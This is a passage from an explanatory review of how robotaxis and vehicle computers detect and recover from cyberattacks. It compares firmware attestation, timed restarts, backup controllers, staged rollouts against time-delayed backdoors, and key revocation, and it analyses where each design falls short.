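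Another constraint is that ECUs typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is often too little time to check all their firmware. Some published designs let the ECU start before the check is complete and finish it in the background, and another checks the firmware when the car shuts down. An attacker could exploit the time before the background check finishes or the time after the shutdown check.

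An HSM also has to last as long as the car. Its root keys and startup code often can't be changed, and it can store only a limited number of keys. Newer signature methods that resist quantum computers may need much larger keys and signatures, which could exceed the memory engineers set aside a decade earlier.

### Switching to a fallback perception module

Restarting a computer is risky while the car is moving. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) used QCar, a small research vehicle, to test a way to replace altered files without a restart. The vehicle's main computer regularly computed digests of the object detector's weights and settings. If a digest didn't match the trusted value, the computer switched to a fallback perception module and restored the original files.

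The researchers altered the files five times in each test condition, at vehicle speeds of 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second and with checks every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. The system detected every change. In one recorded run, it detected the change within 0.030 seconds and restored the files in another 0.002 seconds. In a separate run, the vehicle still stopped correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds after the attack.

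Five trials per condition are few, but more would add little, because any change to a file changes its digest. The detection time is a bigger problem, because the attack in the 0.030-second run began at exactly 25 seconds, a multiple of both 1 and 5, and so may have come just before a scheduled check. If checks are 5 seconds apart, a change made just after one could go unnoticed for 5 seconds, while a car at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres.

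The tests also did not let the attacker interfere with the checker, which apparently ran on the computer under attack. An attacker with arbitrary access to that computer could make the checker report a match every time. The attacker could also restore the correct file before each check, replace the trusted digest if the computer can write to it, or alter the fallback module. A separate processor would have to read the files, hold the trusted digests and control the switch. Even this setup wouldn't reveal a change made only to the copy of the detector running in memory.

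File checks also can't reveal that unaltered software is receiving false data. To detect this, Tsai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise unusual behaviour, using a laser shone into the vehicle's depth camera as the attack. The best classifier detected 89% of the samples recorded under attack, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 22% of the normal samples. A car that switched to its fallback module at every alarm would therefore rarely use its main module.

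### ECUs that check one another

A car also has dozens of smaller computers to restore, called electronic control units (ECUs). *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes DACER, a design that separates restoring an ECU's firmware from restarting the ECU. An ECU can restore its stored firmware at any time without interrupting the running program, which is already in memory. But the malware keeps running until the ECU restarts, and restarting the brake ECU at the wrong moment could cause a crash. DACER therefore lets each ECU restore its own firmware, while the car's main controller decides when it restarts.

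Each ECU has a protected area on its processor and a storage controller that keeps the last good firmware. A repair takes five steps:

1. The protected area checks randomly chosen blocks of the ECU's firmware every few seconds. If a block is wrong, the storage controller restores the previous version.
2. At regular intervals, the protected areas in a group of ECUs use a shared key and counter to choose one ECU for questioning and several others as verifiers. They also compute the same secret value.
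3. The chosen ECU's protected area releases the secret only if every check since the last restart has passed.
4. If a verifier doesn't receive the right value, and has passed its own checks, it sends an authenticated report to the main controller.
5. The main controller restarts the faulty ECU when it judges this to be safe.

The prototype consisted of six Raspberry Pi computers connected by a CAN bus. Choosing the ECUs and computing the secret took 14.5 milliseconds, checking the answer took 7.8 milliseconds, and restoring the storage took 1.3 seconds. Random writes to storage were 4.6% slower with the extra bookkeeping, though the difference may be ordinary variation.

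Detection would be slower in a full-size group. Dafoe and colleagues calculated, and confirmed in simulation, that the main controller would take 41 seconds on average to detect a compromised ECU. Most of that time is spent waiting for the ECU's turn, because the controller queries one of the 20 ECUs every 2 seconds and so reaches each one about every 40 seconds. Querying eight at a time would cut the average to 6 seconds. Neither figure includes the wait for a safe moment to restart.

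The calculation also assumes that each firmware check detects the malware 98.2% of the time. Checking 400 random blocks would give this rate if the attacker had altered 1% of the firmware, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.982. If the attacker had altered only one block in 10,000, each check would have about a 4% chance of detecting the malware. With a check every 4 seconds, detection would then take about 100 seconds on average.

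DACER is therefore better suited to removing malware than to stopping a sudden attack, which can cause a crash within seconds. It covers only malware that changes stored firmware, and it assumes the protected areas and storage controllers are secure. Because all the ECUs in a group share a key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip could forge the others' responses. If the main controller itself is compromised, its protected area alerts a human, who parks the car and restarts the controller. In an empty robotaxi, the safety monitor would have to do this instead.

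### A timer that the attacker can't stop

All of these designs have to detect an attack before they respond. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, avoid this by restarting the computer on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. The cycle has four stages:

1. The computer restarts, loads its software from read-only memory and keeps every outside connection closed.
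2. A backup controller controls the vehicle while the computer works out how long an attacker with full control would need to cause harm.
3. The computer sets a separate hardware timer for a shorter period. The timer accepts one setting after each restart and ignores any others.
4. The connections open and the main controller takes over. When the timer expires, it forces another restart.

Let δ be the timer setting, T the time a restart takes, and x the vehicle's state. In the notation used for safety monitors, the setting is safe if

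Reach(x, δ + T) ⊆ R.

The attacker can therefore send any commands until the timer expires, and the vehicle will still be recoverable when the backup controller takes over. The formula includes T because the motors keep following the last command during the restart. If the vehicle is already too close to danger for any setting to be safe, the connections stay closed while the backup controller moves it away. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) gives the example of a drone that an attacker steers towards a forbidden zone. The timer expires before the drone gets there, and the backup controller brings it back.

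Restarts reduce the main controller's availability more when the vehicle or machine can become unsafe quickly. For a warehouse heating system, Abdi and colleagues calculated safe periods of up to 6,235 seconds, and the main controller was available 99.9% of the time. For a small laboratory helicopter, the longest safe period was 1.23 seconds and each restart took 0.39 seconds, so the main controller was available only 64.3% of the time on average.

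A car in traffic is closer to the helicopter. If the attacker can produce a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car in the earlier example starts to leave its lane after √(2 × 0.85/5) ≈ 0.58 seconds. With a restart time of 0.39 seconds, the main controller could run for at most 0.19 seconds at a time. The real limit would be lower because the backup controller would also have to stop the sideways drift. If a robotaxi's main computer took 20 seconds to restart, the car would travel 300 metres at 15 metres per second with no working main controller.

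These restarts make more sense for small controllers, or for a main computer while the car is parked. A nightly restart at the depot would remove malware that exists only in memory, but it would not guarantee against a crash during the day.

### Why a clean restart can bring the attacker back

A restart clears a computer's memory, but the computer then loads the same program with the same flaws, and an attacker who got in once can use the same method again. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists frequent restarts among four main software security practices, but it overstates their benefit in suggesting that they can keep vulnerabilities from accumulating.

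The safety guarantee allows for this, because it assumes that the attacker regains control as soon as the connections open. Restarts on a fixed schedule, without the calculation in stage 2, have no such guarantee. Abdi and colleagues show that these scheduled restarts help most when an attack needs longer than one period to succeed. In one of their examples, restarts temporarily made damage more likely, because attacks were most likely to succeed soon after startup and each restart gave the attacker another chance.

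A backdoor in the clean image is harder to deal with. If the backdoor is only in the main controller, the guarantee still holds, because the timer limits whatever that controller does. But if it is in the backup controller or the program that sets the timer, the computer runs the attacker's code during the period that is supposed to be safe. The researchers exclude this case by assuming the original image contains bugs but no malicious code. An insider or a compromised build server can make that assumption false.

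### Restarts, redundancy and backup controllers compared

In *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) use one mathematical model to describe several recovery designs. They divide time into steps and calculate how long a vehicle can spend in each condition, such as compromised or restarting, before it becomes unsafe. Their example is a car that uses adaptive cruise control to follow another car, with a new command every 0.1 seconds.

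| Design | What starts the recovery | Controller running | Controller running correctly | Largest loss of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a crash | The attack crashes the software | 83% | 33% | 0.090 |
| Several different controllers (BFT++) | The attack crashes one of them | 75% | 50% | 0.109 |
| Regular restarts (YOLO) | Timer | 50% | 0% | 0.115 |
| Two controllers taking turns | Timer | 50% | 0% | 0.115 |
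| Regular restarts with a backup controller | Timer | 80% | 20% | 0.132 |
| Simplex | Monitor | 100% | 0% | 0.130 |

The percentages describe the worst case during one attack. The gap between the cars started at 3 in the model's units and had to stay above 2 for safety. Every design met that limit, and the differences in the last column are small. Those differences also depend on settings such as the restart time, which was 0.5 seconds in the YOLO design but 0.1 in two of the others.

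The second column matters more for choosing a design. Two of the designs start recovery only after the attack crashes something. A crash is plausible when an outsider exploits a memory error, especially if each controller runs a different version of the software. But a backdoor or a malicious signed update needn't crash anything, so these two designs might never start recovery. Designs that use timers or monitors don't depend on a crash.

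Al Maruf and colleagues conclude that Simplex, which relies on a safety monitor, is unsuitable for systems under cyberattack because an attacker may exploit the same weakness in the main and backup controllers. But they tested it only against random failures, so their tests don't show that it fails under attack. An attacker is also much less likely to find a shared weakness if the monitor and backup controller have their own hardware and build pipeline. Simplex does leave the main computer compromised, so a robotaxi needs a way to restore it after the backup controller has stopped the car.

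### A backdoor that outlasts the trial

Restoring one car isn't enough if the whole fleet has the same malicious release. Companies try to catch bad releases early with a staged rollout, in which a few cars get an update first and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a company with 4,000 robotaxis tries each release on 1% of them for 7 days. If the cars drive 15 hours a day, the trial covers

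40 × 15 × 7 = 4,200 hours.

A fault that occurs at random once in 1,000 hours would appear at least once with a probability of 1 − e^(−4.2) ≈ 98.5%. A backdoor set to wait 30 days would not appear at all. Trying the release on 10% of the fleet would increase the driving tenfold and still reveal nothing. The attacker can count the 30 days separately in each car or choose a fixed date:

| Day | Delay counted from installation | Fixed date |
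|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 cars install the release | 40 cars install the release |
| 7 | The trial ends and the other 3,960 install it | The trial ends and the other 3,960 install it |
| 30 | The backdoor activates in 40 cars | The backdoor activates in all 4,000 |
| 37 | It activates in the other 3,960 | |

In the first case, the trial cars give the company a week's warning, but only if somebody recognises the failures as an attack. In the second, they give none. A 31-day trial would catch this backdoor but miss one set to wait 60 days. It would also leave most of the fleet without security fixes for a month.

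Engineers can instead run the finished release on test computers with the clock set forward. This inexpensive test would expose a simple date trigger, but not one that depends on a radio signal or a particular location. The company could also keep a fifth of its cars on the previous release for two months. If the backdoor then activated in the other cars, these 800 could still run, but they would lack two months of fixes.

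### Revoking keys, rolling back and grounding cars

If an attacker has misused a signing key, the company has to make its cars reject that key. Revoking it immediately could leave the cars unable to start, because the same key probably signed their legitimate software. The company should first sign a clean release with a new key and install it, and only then revoke the old one. The hardware security module (HSM) has to enforce the revocation, since a compromised main processor could ignore it. If the stolen key is a root key that nobody can change after manufacture, the company may have to replace the hardware.

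A car can use release numbers to reject old software. Medam and Bruce describe enforcing these numbers with a counter in protected memory, which would also block the company from rolling back to an earlier release. The company could avoid this by raising the counter only after a release has proved reliable. It could also rebuild the older code as a new release with a higher number, which takes longer but keeps the protection.

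The company also has to know which release was the last clean one. If the backdoor arrived with last week's build, restoring the previous release may be enough. If it came in a library the company adopted three years ago, every stored release may contain it, and engineers will have to remove it from the source and rebuild the software.

Until a clean release is ready, the company may have to ground the fleet. It can start with parked cars, which only need an order not to begin another trip. Cars on the road are harder to ground, because they would have to rely on the suspect software to drive back to the depot. Their backup controllers can pull them over, but if 320 cars stop in one city and crews can restore or tow 20 an hour, clearing them takes 16 hours. If the backdoor hasn't activated yet, the company has to weigh the risk of letting those cars finish their trips against that of stopping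 them all in the street.
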